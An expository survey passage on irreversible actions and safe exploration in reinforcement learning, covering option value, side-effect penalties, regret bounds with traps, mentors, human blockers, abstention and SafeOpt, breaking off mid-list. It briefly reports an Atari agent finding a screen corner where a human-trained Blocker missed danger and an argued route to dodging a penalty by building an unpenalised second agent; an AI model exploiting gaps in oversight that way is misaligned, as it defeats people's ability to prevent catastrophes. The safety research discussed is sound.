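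A limited trial is sometimes an alternative to both waiting and full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a test in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. After a test, the regulator would release the system or withdraw it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans argued for small-scale experiments that reveal harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. Whether a small experiment limits the damage depends on the kind of harm.

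### When a small trial can cause the whole loss

Freeman's landowner risked 1% of the forest and therefore 1% of the loss. Attanasi and Montesano also assume that harm is proportional to the area cleared, and Gans assumes that it is proportional to adoption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster harms only the sectors using the technology.

Now suppose that the forest holds a steep hillside together. If the forest is protecting the valley, clearing even 1% of it will bring down the whole slope, which costs the full 20. The 1% trial is then worth 0.02 + 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5.02 instead of 14.92. The landowner would do better to clear everything now and get 7, since a small trial carries the same risk and brings in a smaller harvest. If the landslide would cost 1,000 instead of 20, both plans would be worth far less than nothing, even with a trial ten times smaller, and the landowner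 should leave the forest alone.

As with the landslide, one short run of the new method could burn down the same factory as a month of full production. Similarly, releasing ten foreign beetles instead of ten thousand doesn't make it safe to test whether they would spread, if ten are enough to start a population.

Smaller trials are sometimes safer because they make the disaster less likely. For example, a short run gives the equipment less time to overheat. The company can then use a lower probability in its calculation, but it needs a reason beyond the trial's size to believe that the probability is lower. It could also run the trial in a shed far from the factory, which would reduce the loss and so raise the break-even probability.

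The defence of small trials is therefore sound when harm grows with the size of the trial, as it does for many drugs and most new seeds. It fails for anything that can spread or set off a chain reaction, and many of the worst disasters happen in one of these ways.

### Does the prospect of learning always favour caution?

Economists use the term *irreversibility effect* for the idea that people who expect to learn more later should commit to less now. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, shows that it always holds for an all-or-nothing choice like the landowner's, provided the information comes with time. Better information makes waiting more valuable but doesn't change the value of clearing now, because someone who has cleared the forest has no choice left to make. So if waiting was already best, it will still be best. Epstein also proves the effect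 for a planner who can pave over any share of a piece of farmland.

It can fail when people choose how much to commit and today's choice also affects how well they can use the information. One of Epstein's examples is a saver who expects to get a better forecast of investment returns next year. Spending money now is irreversible, so the saver might want to keep more to invest once the forecast arrives. But the forecast also makes the saver better off in the future on average, which is a reason to spend more today. Which effect is stronger depends on the saver's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. Expecting the forecast leads the saver to save more if this measure is below 1 and less if it is above 1. At exactly 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, the forecast makes no difference to saving.

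Another example is a firm that has to order machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can't easily replace machines, the prospect of better price information can lead the firm to order *more* machines, so that it can expand if the price is high.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think economists have overstated the importance of these exceptions. They measure flexibility by how much freedom a choice leaves for later, and the most flexible choice isn't always the smallest commitment. On that definition, they argue, the irreversibility effect does hold for Epstein's firm. They accept that some exceptions are genuine but consider them special and probably unimportant in practice. The saver's case seems to be one of the genuine ones, since *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*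 confirms that the effect fails for people who are unwilling to shift their spending from one period to another.

For a dangerous trial, the condition about where the information comes from matters more than the exceptions. The company either runs the trial or doesn't, so Epstein's simple proof applies, but only if the company will learn something while it waits.

### When waiting does the damage

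So far, the landowner who waits has lost only a harvest. Suppose instead that the trees carry a disease, and clearing them now would get rid of it. If the landowner waits, the disease may spread to the neighbouring orchards, which would cost 100 and leave the land useless for farming. Waiting for the study is then worth 15 if the disease doesn't spread and −100 if it does. Waiting is better than clearing now only if the chance of spreading is below about 7%.

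The OECD gives climate change as an example. A government faces an irreversible loss whether it cuts emissions now or waits. Some people argue for waiting until the science is better, because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime and some of the damage will be permanent. The government has to estimate how likely and how large each loss is, because irreversibility alone doesn't favor either choice.

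Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that a government should start with less of a policy than it otherwise would if it may be unable to cut back later, and with more if it may be unable to expand later. If both are possible, the best starting level can be higher or lower. Refusing a dangerous trial can also be irreversible, for example for a patient whose disease will soon be too advanced to treat.

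### Agents that try to keep their options open

Around 2018, AI researchers began designing learning agents to prefer keeping their options open. They wanted to prevent side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase because nobody told it to be careful. In "Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability" (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed a penalty called *relative reachability*. After each action, the agent is penalized for states it can no longer reach but could have reached by doing nothing. In a simple grid world, the penalty made an agent take a longer route to avoid pushing a box into a corner, where the box would be stuck for good.

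Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation* in "Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" (2020). The method penalizes an agent whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, to discourage the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need. The method worked in small grid worlds even when the other goals were chosen at random. Later the same year, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli found that a single random goal was enough to prevent many side effects in SafeLife, a much more complex game.

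An agent that values open options may try to stop other people from closing them. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent takes sushi away from a hungry person because eating it is irreversible. In simple settings, comparing each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes this incentive. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2020 that an agent could get around attainable utility preservation by building a second agent that doesn't pay the penalty. Both penalties also require the agent to predict what it could still do after each action, and while it is learning, it has the least evidence about actions it has never tried.

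## Why can a learner not find out by trying which actions are irreversible?

An agent can keep its options open only if it knows which actions would close them. The usual way to acquire missing knowledge is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour those that earn more. This fails for irreversible actions because the agent has to take an action to learn what it does.

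*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 points. A direct route takes 10 steps and earns 90, but it goes through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, more than the safe route, but a robot that keeps taking it will almost surely be destroyed. Over 23 or more trips, the safe route has the higher expected total.

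A robot that knows about the 1% risk can do this sum, but one that doesn't can't learn the risk from its own record, because every robot that is still running has a record of zero attacks. Fifty trips through the crowd carry a 40% risk of destruction, but if the robot survives them, its data look the same as they would on a harmless route, so its experience can only make the route look safer.

### Guarantees that assume no mistake is permanent

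A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Researchers often judge a learner by its *regret*, which is how much more reward the best policy would have received than the learner did. Every learner makes some mistakes, so the usual goal is *vanishing regret*, meaning that the regret per step shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. A learner with vanishing regret may do badly for the first thousand steps, but in the long run its average reward per step is nearly as high as the best policy's.

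Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a guarantee for an algorithm called UCRL2. It works in a Markov decision process, an environment with a set of states in which the reward and the chances of moving to each next state depend only on the current state and action. The algorithm follows a principle known as "optimism in the face of uncertainty":

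1. Work out which environments are still plausible, given the observations so far.
2. Pick the plausible environment in which the learner could earn the most.
3. Follow the best policy for that environment for a while, then repeat with the new data.

Optimism is useful because a learner that acts on a favourable guess either gets the reward it expected or gets less and eventually drops the guess. Optimism also leads the learner towards any state it has never visited, because the learner assumes that such a state gives the maximum reward until it learns otherwise.

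This works only if wrong guesses are cheap. UCRL2 assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so a single step can't cost more than 1. If losses had no limit, one exploratory step could cost more than all the later steps earn back. It also assumes that the environment has a finite *diameter* D. To find the diameter, take the two states that are hardest to travel between and count the average number of steps that the quickest policy needs. A bad move then costs roughly D steps of lost reward before the learner is back where it was. With S states and A actions, the regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than:

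34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

The limit on total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, T, so running the learner four times as long roughly halves the limit on regret per step. But the limit is also proportional to D, the environment's diameter. If the environment contains a *trap*, a state from which the agent can never regain the results it could have had, no policy leads back from it, so D is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee. Jaksch and his co-authors say that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting results of this kind.

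An environment in which the agent can get back to every state from every other is often called *ergodic*, though some authors call it "communicating" and keep "ergodic" for stricter conditions. Peters and Gell-Mann used "ergodic" for a different idea, that the average over one long run equals the average over many runs. Baumann and colleagues connect the two ideas by proving that the two averages agree in the long run if a policy always leads into the same set of recurring states, wherever the agent starts, given a mild technical condition. The crowd example doesn't meet the requirement about recurring states, because a robot that starts out destroyed never makes another delivery.

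The other common assumption is that someone resets the environment after each attempt, or "episode", as in a video game. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a variant without resets, but the researcher compares the learner only with the best it could still do after its own past choices, so entering a trap counts for very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that such an agent counts as a success once it is in a trap, because all its actions are equally bad from then on.

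Resets are realistic for a chess program or a simulated car. Kosoy argues that they are not for surgery or flying a spaceship, unless a simulation captures everything that matters in the physical world. Algorithms that have these guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because at some stage they explore at random.

Even where nothing is dangerous, optimism can fail if the learner can't reach every state. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives an example from the game Breakout. A player who starts with a solid wall of bricks can never produce one particular arrangement with a hole in the middle. An optimistic learner that has this arrangement on its list of states assumes that reaching it would bring a high reward and keeps trying. The paper's algorithm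 stops trying to reach a state after enough failed attempts. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric present it as working in any finite Markov decision process without prior knowledge, but they also assume that the agent can return to its starting state from anywhere it can go, which rules out traps.

### Heaven or hell

A cleverer algorithm could not do without these assumptions, as an example in Hutter (2000), *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, shows. The example has two possible environments. In one, choosing action a at the start brings a reward of 1 on every step forever ("heaven"), and choosing action b brings 0 forever ("hell"). In the other, a leads to hell and b leads to heaven. The learner sees the same things in both environments before it chooses.

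Suppose the learner picks a with probability q. However it arrives at q, it must use the same q in both environments, because it has the same information in both. The best policy earns T over T steps, so the learner's expected regret is:

- (1 − q) · T if a leads to heaven
- q · T if b leads to heaven

These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. A coin toss gives exactly T/2 in both environments, and no other rule has a better worst case. The regret per step is therefore one half for every T.

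The result is different when a learner chooses between two levers with no lasting effects, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0. If the first lever it pulls pays nothing, it switches to the other. Its total regret is at most 1, so its average regret over T pulls is at most 1/T, which approaches zero as T grows. In both problems a single action reveals which option is better, but the learner can still use that information only in the lever problem.

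Kosoy uses a slight variation, in which the good action gives a reward of 1 as long as the agent keeps choosing it and the bad action leads to a trap. Two environments are enough to show that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can have vanishing regret wherever traps are possible.

Letting the learner abstain doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a third action safely gives a reward of 0.6 per step. A learner that always takes it has a regret of 0.4 per step in both environments. This is better than tossing a coin, but the regret doesn't vanish, because missing heaven also counts as a loss. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) also proves that vanishing regret is impossible for learners that may abstain if every situation is too unlike the familiar ones.

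The argument holds only if the learner cannot tell the two actions apart before trying one. A warning label, a good simulation or a mentor who knows the answer would defeat it. The argument also doesn't rule out low regret. If the learner has good reason to be 99.9% sure that action a leads to heaven, it can choose a and expect a regret of only 0.001 per step. That never shrinks, however long the learner runs, but it may well be good enough. The low regret comes entirely from what the learner knew before trying either action.

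### An agent that must try everything

Hutter thought it unfair to charge an agent with T lost rewards for one choice that it had no way of getting right. He suggested judging each choice from the history the agent actually has, so that the fatal choice counts as a single error. This idea led to a standard called *asymptotic optimality*. In its strong form, it requires that in every computable environment the following gap shrinks to zero with probability 1:

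V*(h) − V^π(h)

Here h is everything that has happened so far. V^π(h) is the expected future reward from that point under the agent's policy π, with distant rewards counting for less, and V*(h) is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same point. A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including worlds whose rules change halfway through. A weak form requires only that the gap between V*(h) and V^π(h), averaged over time, shrinks to zero.

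An agent in a trap meets this standard because, if every future reward is 0 whatever the agent does, V* and V^π are both 0. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that an agent can even achieve the weak form by walking into traps. The standard is therefore much easier to meet than vanishing regret, and one might hope a careful agent could meet it safely.

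Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that if an agent meets the strong standard, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually either perishes or loses the ability to perish. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose many ordinary abilities, such as being able to cross a road, before it could no longer destroy itself.

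The theorem's one condition, called "No Heaven", is that no course of action in the true environment brings nearly the maximum reward forever. Occasional maximal rewards are allowed. The condition is needed because an agent that already gets nearly the maximum has nothing better to find and could safely stop exploring.

The main step of the proof shows that the agent has to try everything over and over. Suppose the agent can always press a red button, but presses it seven times and then never again.

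1. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the eighth press, which brings maximal reward forever. A program could simulate this environment, so the agent must become optimal there too.
2. The agent never makes the eighth press, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way.
3. In the second environment, one more press would earn the maximum. By the No Heaven condition, the agent is earning less than that. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

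The agent must therefore press the button infinitely often. The same reasoning applies to any course of action that a program could carry out, in any recognizable situation that keeps coming up. If such a course of action has a probability of at least ε > 0 of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

With the factory's repeated trials, the risk might shrink or the company might stop. But here the definition of "accessible" keeps the risk at ε or above, and the agent can never stop because it must be optimal.

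One author wondered as a child whether jumping from a great height would let him fly. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An agent that met the strong standard would have to jump to find out.

The theorem concerns agents whose guarantee covers all computable environments, including ones where the eighth press of a button opens heaven, so it doesn't show that every learning agent destroys itself. An agent that knows enough to rule out such environments can stop pressing. The theorem sets no time limit, so destruction might take a day or a billion years. Cohen and colleagues also accept that an event could become inaccessible for some odd reason that has little to do with incapacity.

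The danger also arises outside the proof, in an agent called BayesExp that meets the weak standard. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it calculates that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Planning over future beliefs

The best reply is that an agent doesn't need such a guarantee. It can start with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the different environments it might be in, and choose the plan with the highest expected reward. To do this, it works out what it would believe and do after each possible observation. A planner that does this perfectly is called *Bayes-optimal*. It explores "only insofar as it helps to maximise the expected return" (*VariBAD*, 2019).

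Suppose the delivery robot has 100 trips to make and faces a simpler kind of crowd, which is either harmless or certain to destroy any robot that enters. The robot puts the chance of a hostile crowd at 20%. It can also give up one trip to watch the crowd from a distance, which reveals for certain which kind it is. Its decision tree has three branches:

- **Always take the safe route:** 100 × 80 = 8,000.
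- **Take the direct route at once:** 9,000 if the crowd is harmless (80%) and 0 if it is hostile (20%), so 7,200 on average.
- **Watch first:** if the crowd is harmless (80%), take the direct route 99 times for 8,910. If it is hostile (20%), take the safe route 99 times for 7,920. The average is 8,712.

The robot should watch first, just as the company did better by simulating before its trial. The totals already include both the value of the information and the risk of harm.

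With only 5 trips left, the three branches are worth 400, 360 and 352, so the robot should take the safe route and will never find out whether the crowd is hostile. If it couldn't watch, it should enter the crowd only if the chance of hostility were below 1 in 9, however many trips remained. At a 20% chance, it would stay on the safe route forever. If the crowd were harmless, the robot would lose 10 points on every trip, so its regret wouldn't vanish and it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal, even though its plan was the best one available given what it knew.

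Cohen and colleagues work through a case where a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring even though nothing can destroy it. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that this step never comes. Each step's reward counts 10% less than the one before. At the start, the agent should try the uncertain action, since one attempt raises its expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the action still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it ever will is about 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should settle for the certain 1/2. If the rewards of 1 were due to start at step 150, the agent will miss them. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

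Even an agent whose only goal is to learn has a reason to avoid traps. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) describes a small maze with 25 positions, three of which hold an agent permanently. An agent that explores without planning will probably get stuck before it learns the layout, and then it can't learn the rest. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) considers a robot whose only task is to map hidden hazards. The paper measures how much the robot would learn from a path by the expected reduction in uncertainty about the hazards, and weighs this against the chance that the robot fails on the way. The delivery robot doesn't need such a measure, because it uses information about the crowd only to choose a route.

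### A planner is only as good as its prior

Suppose an agent has a routine that earns 0.3 per step, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its prior gives an 80% probability to the hypothesis that any departure from the routine leads to a reward of 0 forever. Departing then has an expected reward of at most 0.2 per step, so the agent sticks to the routine. As long as it does, this hypothesis predicts the same observations as the alternatives, so nothing the agent sees can change the 80%.

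Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. They prove that for any policy a computer can follow, there is a prior that makes a Bayes-optimal agent stick to that policy, as long as the policy's expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero. Such an agent, predicting a sequence of zeros and ones, could keep getting only a third of them right, even though random guessing would get half. They regard these priors as unnatural, but nobody has found an accepted way to identify natural ones.

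Ergodic environments are an exception. If the agent considers only these environments and looks further and further ahead, it eventually acts optimally. None of them contains a hell, so no mistake is permanent, and a bad prior only delays optimal behavior.

A prior can also make an agent too bold. If a robot can't watch the crowd and puts the chance of hostility at 5% when 20% would be more reasonable, it will walk in. If the crowd is hostile, the robot gets no chance to use what it has learned. Experience doesn't reliably correct either error, because an agent that is too fearful never collects the evidence and one that is too bold may collect it too late.

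The other difficulty is computation. The delivery robot had three plans to compare, but a planner with many actions has to consider everything it might observe and believe along the way. In an example from *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the number of combinations of states and beliefs quadruples at every step, reaching over a million after 10 steps and over a trillion after 20. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) notes that exact solutions are intractable, which is why much of the research is about approximations.

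This matters less without traps. UCRL2 doesn't plan over its future beliefs, but its regret still vanishes because it can recover from every mistake. An agent that falls short of the Bayes-optimal plan has no such guarantee when traps are possible. In *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy argues that Bayes-optimality still makes sense as a goal in that setting, but that finding the best plan is NP-hard, even if every action has a fixed outcome. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve all such problems in a time that grows only polynomially with their size. There is also a limit on how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best plan in every case. These results are about the hardest cases, and many practical problems may be much easier, as the delivery robot's was.

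## How much can be learned without running the risk?

A learner that starts with no knowledge can't tell a trap from a good action without trying both. Safe learning therefore needs something more, such as a person who steps in, a mentor to ask, or a starting point already known to be safe. Each of these protects the learner only to the extent that its underlying assumption holds.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

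The most direct method is to have someone watch the learner and stop it in time, as a driving instructor does. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on reinforcement learning programs playing three Atari games. It treated certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame. Whenever the program was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the program a penalty. The researchers then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions and take over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

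Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and reduced the death rate in Road Runner from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

An earlier version of the Blocker had done much worse in Road Runner. In that game, a player can score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found a corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The death rate then rose almost to what it was without oversight. If a learner can gain from a forbidden action, its random exploration will tend to find any gap in the Blocker's training.

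Penalizing catastrophes without blocking them didn't work either. Agents lost many points for each catastrophe but never completely stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agent gradually forgot what it had learned about the danger and had to cause more catastrophes to relearn it.

The main obstacle is human time. In Pong, the person spent about 0.8 seconds on each observation, one observation in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 such examples. Collecting them therefore took 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days. Human labour is still a concern in robotics. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that learn under human supervision generally rely on the operator to watch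 the robot and decide when to take over. The paper's method trains a second agent to make these decisions but keeps a human as a backup.

The method also assumes that the person can recognize the danger in time. Saunders and his co-authors used only catastrophes that someone could prevent at the last moment. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and then fail to recognize the danger when a machine begins one. In that case, it is safer to ask the person what they would do than to wait for them to object.

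### A mentor who can show the way

A *mentor* is a person or system that an agent can ask what to do in a given situation. Kosoy gave one of the first guarantees for an agent with a mentor in an environment with traps. On each step, the agent either acts or watches the mentor act. The guarantee requires that the mentor never enters a trap and has at least a small probability of choosing the best action in every state. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the mentor, and drops any that become too improbable. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the mentor would sometimes take that action.

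A mentor who chose at random among the safe actions would be enough, because the agent relies on the mentor only to learn which actions are safe and works out for itself which of them is best. If the agent plans about H steps ahead, its total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of times it needs the mentor grows roughly as H^(1/4). Planning 16 times as far ahead therefore roughly doubles the number of times it needs the mentor and halves the limit on regret per step.

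Kosoy's proof requires finitely many states and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. If the mentor occasionally does something fatal, the agent may classify that action as safe.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, *Mentee*, doesn't need a finite number of states. It starts with a prior over all computable environments and over possible mentors, and it hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more by watching. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because the prior contains finite uncertainty, Mentee can learn only a finite amount, and the probability that it calls the mentor shrinks to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

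An approximate version of Mentee ran on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee called on the mentor in about 7% of steps and scored higher than both the mentor and three agents that explored by themselves until they fell into traps.

Mentee's *exploration* is safe if the mentor is safe, but the agent may still enter a trap while doing what it believes is best. The guarantee would still hold, because a mentor who took over inside the trap would do no better.

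### Why the total risk must shrink to zero

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set a stricter goal. On each step t, the agent sees a situation xₜ and chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor. Let μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) be the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these numbers, and the agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's product and its own:

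R = ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

The agent never observes μₜ. In real life, people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

The usual standard of vanishing regret per step is far too weak for this purpose, because an agent can meet it and still be almost certain to be destroyed. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent's risks over T steps add up to the square root of T. Over 10,000 steps, they add up to 100, an average of 1% per step, and the agent's chance of survival is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, which is less than 1 in 10⁴³. Over a million steps, the average risk falls to 0.1%, but the chance of survival is even smaller. To have a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 steps, the agent has to keep its average risk to about 1 in a million per step.

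Plaut and his co-authors therefore require the total regret to approach zero as T, the planned length of the run, grows. A designer who plans a longer run must make the agent more cautious from the first step.

The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Formally, if the agent in situation x does what the mentor would do in x′ instead of what the mentor would do in x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number.

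This isn't enough by itself. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 30,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The risk of the other action rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 60,000 in the middle, which is as steep as local generalization allows if L is 1. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections. In the others it has to guess, so its average risk is about 1 in 240,000 per step. Over a million steps, it has about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. Plaut and his co-authors prove that if an algorithm asks less and less often, its regret in the worst case approaches 1, the highest possible value.

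The way out is to assume that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that isn't too complex. A rule with a single cutoff, such as "operate if the tumour is larger than this", is simple enough if the situations are reasonably spread out. A separate coin toss for every section is not. The agent then works as follows:

1. Give each candidate rule a weight, and choose one at random according to the weights.
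2. Look up the action that this rule recommends in the current situation.
3. If the mentor has never recommended that action in a similar situation, ask the mentor.
4. Otherwise, take the action.
5. Every so often, ask the mentor anyway, and reduce the weight of the rules that got the answer wrong.

The weights limit how often the agent makes a mistake, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Together they make both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero as T grows.

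### From avoiding disaster to doing well

A robot that never leaves its charging station avoids most disasters but doesn't deliver anything. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics*, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to cover reward as well, in environments that have traps and infinitely many states and never reset. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare their rewards. If the mentor reaches a state with high reward and the agent gets trapped in one with low reward, the comparison counts all the reward the agent misses as a result.

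They prove that the regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the total regret in avoiding catastrophe, where T is the number of steps. Roughly, this is because one harmful departure from the mentor's path can reduce the reward by at most one unit on each remaining step. The regret per step therefore shrinks towards zero if the total chance of such a departure does. If that chance stayed at 5% however long the run was, the agent could lose 5% of all possible reward, and its regret per step would never vanish.

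The agent never uses the true risks in its decisions, so it can count any harmful departure as a catastrophe. The same behaviour therefore satisfies the guarantee for every definition of catastrophe that meets the local generalization condition.

The guarantee is weak when describing a situation takes many numbers. With n numbers, the bounds on total regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the bounds scale.

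| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Questions as a share of a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The agent must also recognize unfamiliar situations almost perfectly. Suppose a 3.0 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless but anything larger is dangerous. An agent that compares spots only by size will treat a 3.1 mm spot as familiar and apply the wrong advice. Plaut and his co-authors reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent needs only a reliable measure of unfamiliarity, not the full description. But they acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is a major open problem and their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

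The agent's performance also depends on the mentor's. Kosoy's agent can learn to outperform a mediocre mentor, while under this guarantee the agent is only sure to come close to the mentor's results. That offers little protection if the mentor will eventually cause a disaster. *Avoiding Catastrophe* suggests that if no sufficiently safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid that application.

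### Doing nothing when the situation is unfamiliar

A mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. Liaw and Plaut's *Learning When Not to Learn* replaces the mentor with the option to abstain. On each step, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and the reward can't change by more than L per unit of distance from it. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what reward it would have received by committing.

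Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. To show how badly this can go, Liaw and Plaut suppose that committing earns 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the familiar situation. The regret from committing on the first step is then at least L‖x‖ − 1, so the expected regret satisfies:

E[regret] ≥ L · E‖x‖ − 1

If the average distance is infinite, so is the expected regret. The average can be infinite even though every possible distance is finite. For example, the distance might be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each of these infinitely many possibilities adds 1 to the average. The result depends on such extreme distributions. If the average distance is finite, the same calculation gives a finite loss, though possibly an enormous one.

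Caution doesn't help if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose L is 1 and the agent faces 1,000 situations, all at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar one. In one possible world, committing always earns 1. In another, it earns 1 − 1,000 = −999. The two worlds are identical in the familiar situation, so the agent can't tell them apart without committing. If it never commits, it misses 1,000 in the good world. If it commits even once, it loses 999 in the bad one. If the two worlds are equally likely, its expected regret is about 500 either way, or half a point per step. A longer run with a proportionally greater distance gives the same regret per step.

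When at least some situations are familiar enough, the agent can learn within a *trusted region*:

1. Draw a ball around the familiar situation with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T, and always abstain outside it.
2. Divide the ball into small cubes.
3. Commit in each cube until the results show that committing there loses on average, even on the most favourable reading of the data.
4. From then on, abstain in that cube.

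For a million steps, the radius is about 14. Inside the ball, the agent explores boldly, because no single mistake there can cause a loss much greater than 14 times L. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the regret per step tends to zero, because the growing ball eventually covers nearly all situations.

The main drawback is the number of cubes. For a million steps, the agent needs about 2,800 cubes if one number describes each situation, 600,000 if two numbers do, and 1.8 billion if four do. The agent learns about each cube separately, so with four numbers it would never visit most of them. Liaw and Plaut suggest that a better algorithm could use the results from one cube to draw conclusions about its neighbours.

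The agent also has to know L. If the true value is 100 times higher than the designer thought, a mistake inside the trusted region can be 100 times worse. Even when L is right, the guarantee doesn't cover traps. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 steps, but a long enough run can make up for it, whereas a company that loses its factory can't use it to earn back the loss. The method also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false for a pilot in mid-air or a patient whose disease is getting worse.

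### Expanding outward from a safe starting point

Suppose the company wants to run a furnace as hot as it safely can. It can measure a safety margin that must not fall below zero, and its engineers know that the margin never changes by more than 2 per degree. At 100 degrees the margin is 10, so every temperature up to 105 must be safe. The company tries 105 and measures a margin of 8, which shows that everything up to 109 is safe. Continuing this way, it measures 4 at 109, 2 at 111 and 1 at 112, getting ever closer to the true limit of 113 without crossing it.

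Real measurements are noisy, and most machines have more than one setting. Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced a method for such cases, called SafeOpt, in 2015. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate μ(x) for each setting x and a measure of uncertainty σ(x), which is small near settings that someone has already tested. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses a version of SafeOpt to tune a wireless network without letting the service become too poor. The method repeats these steps:

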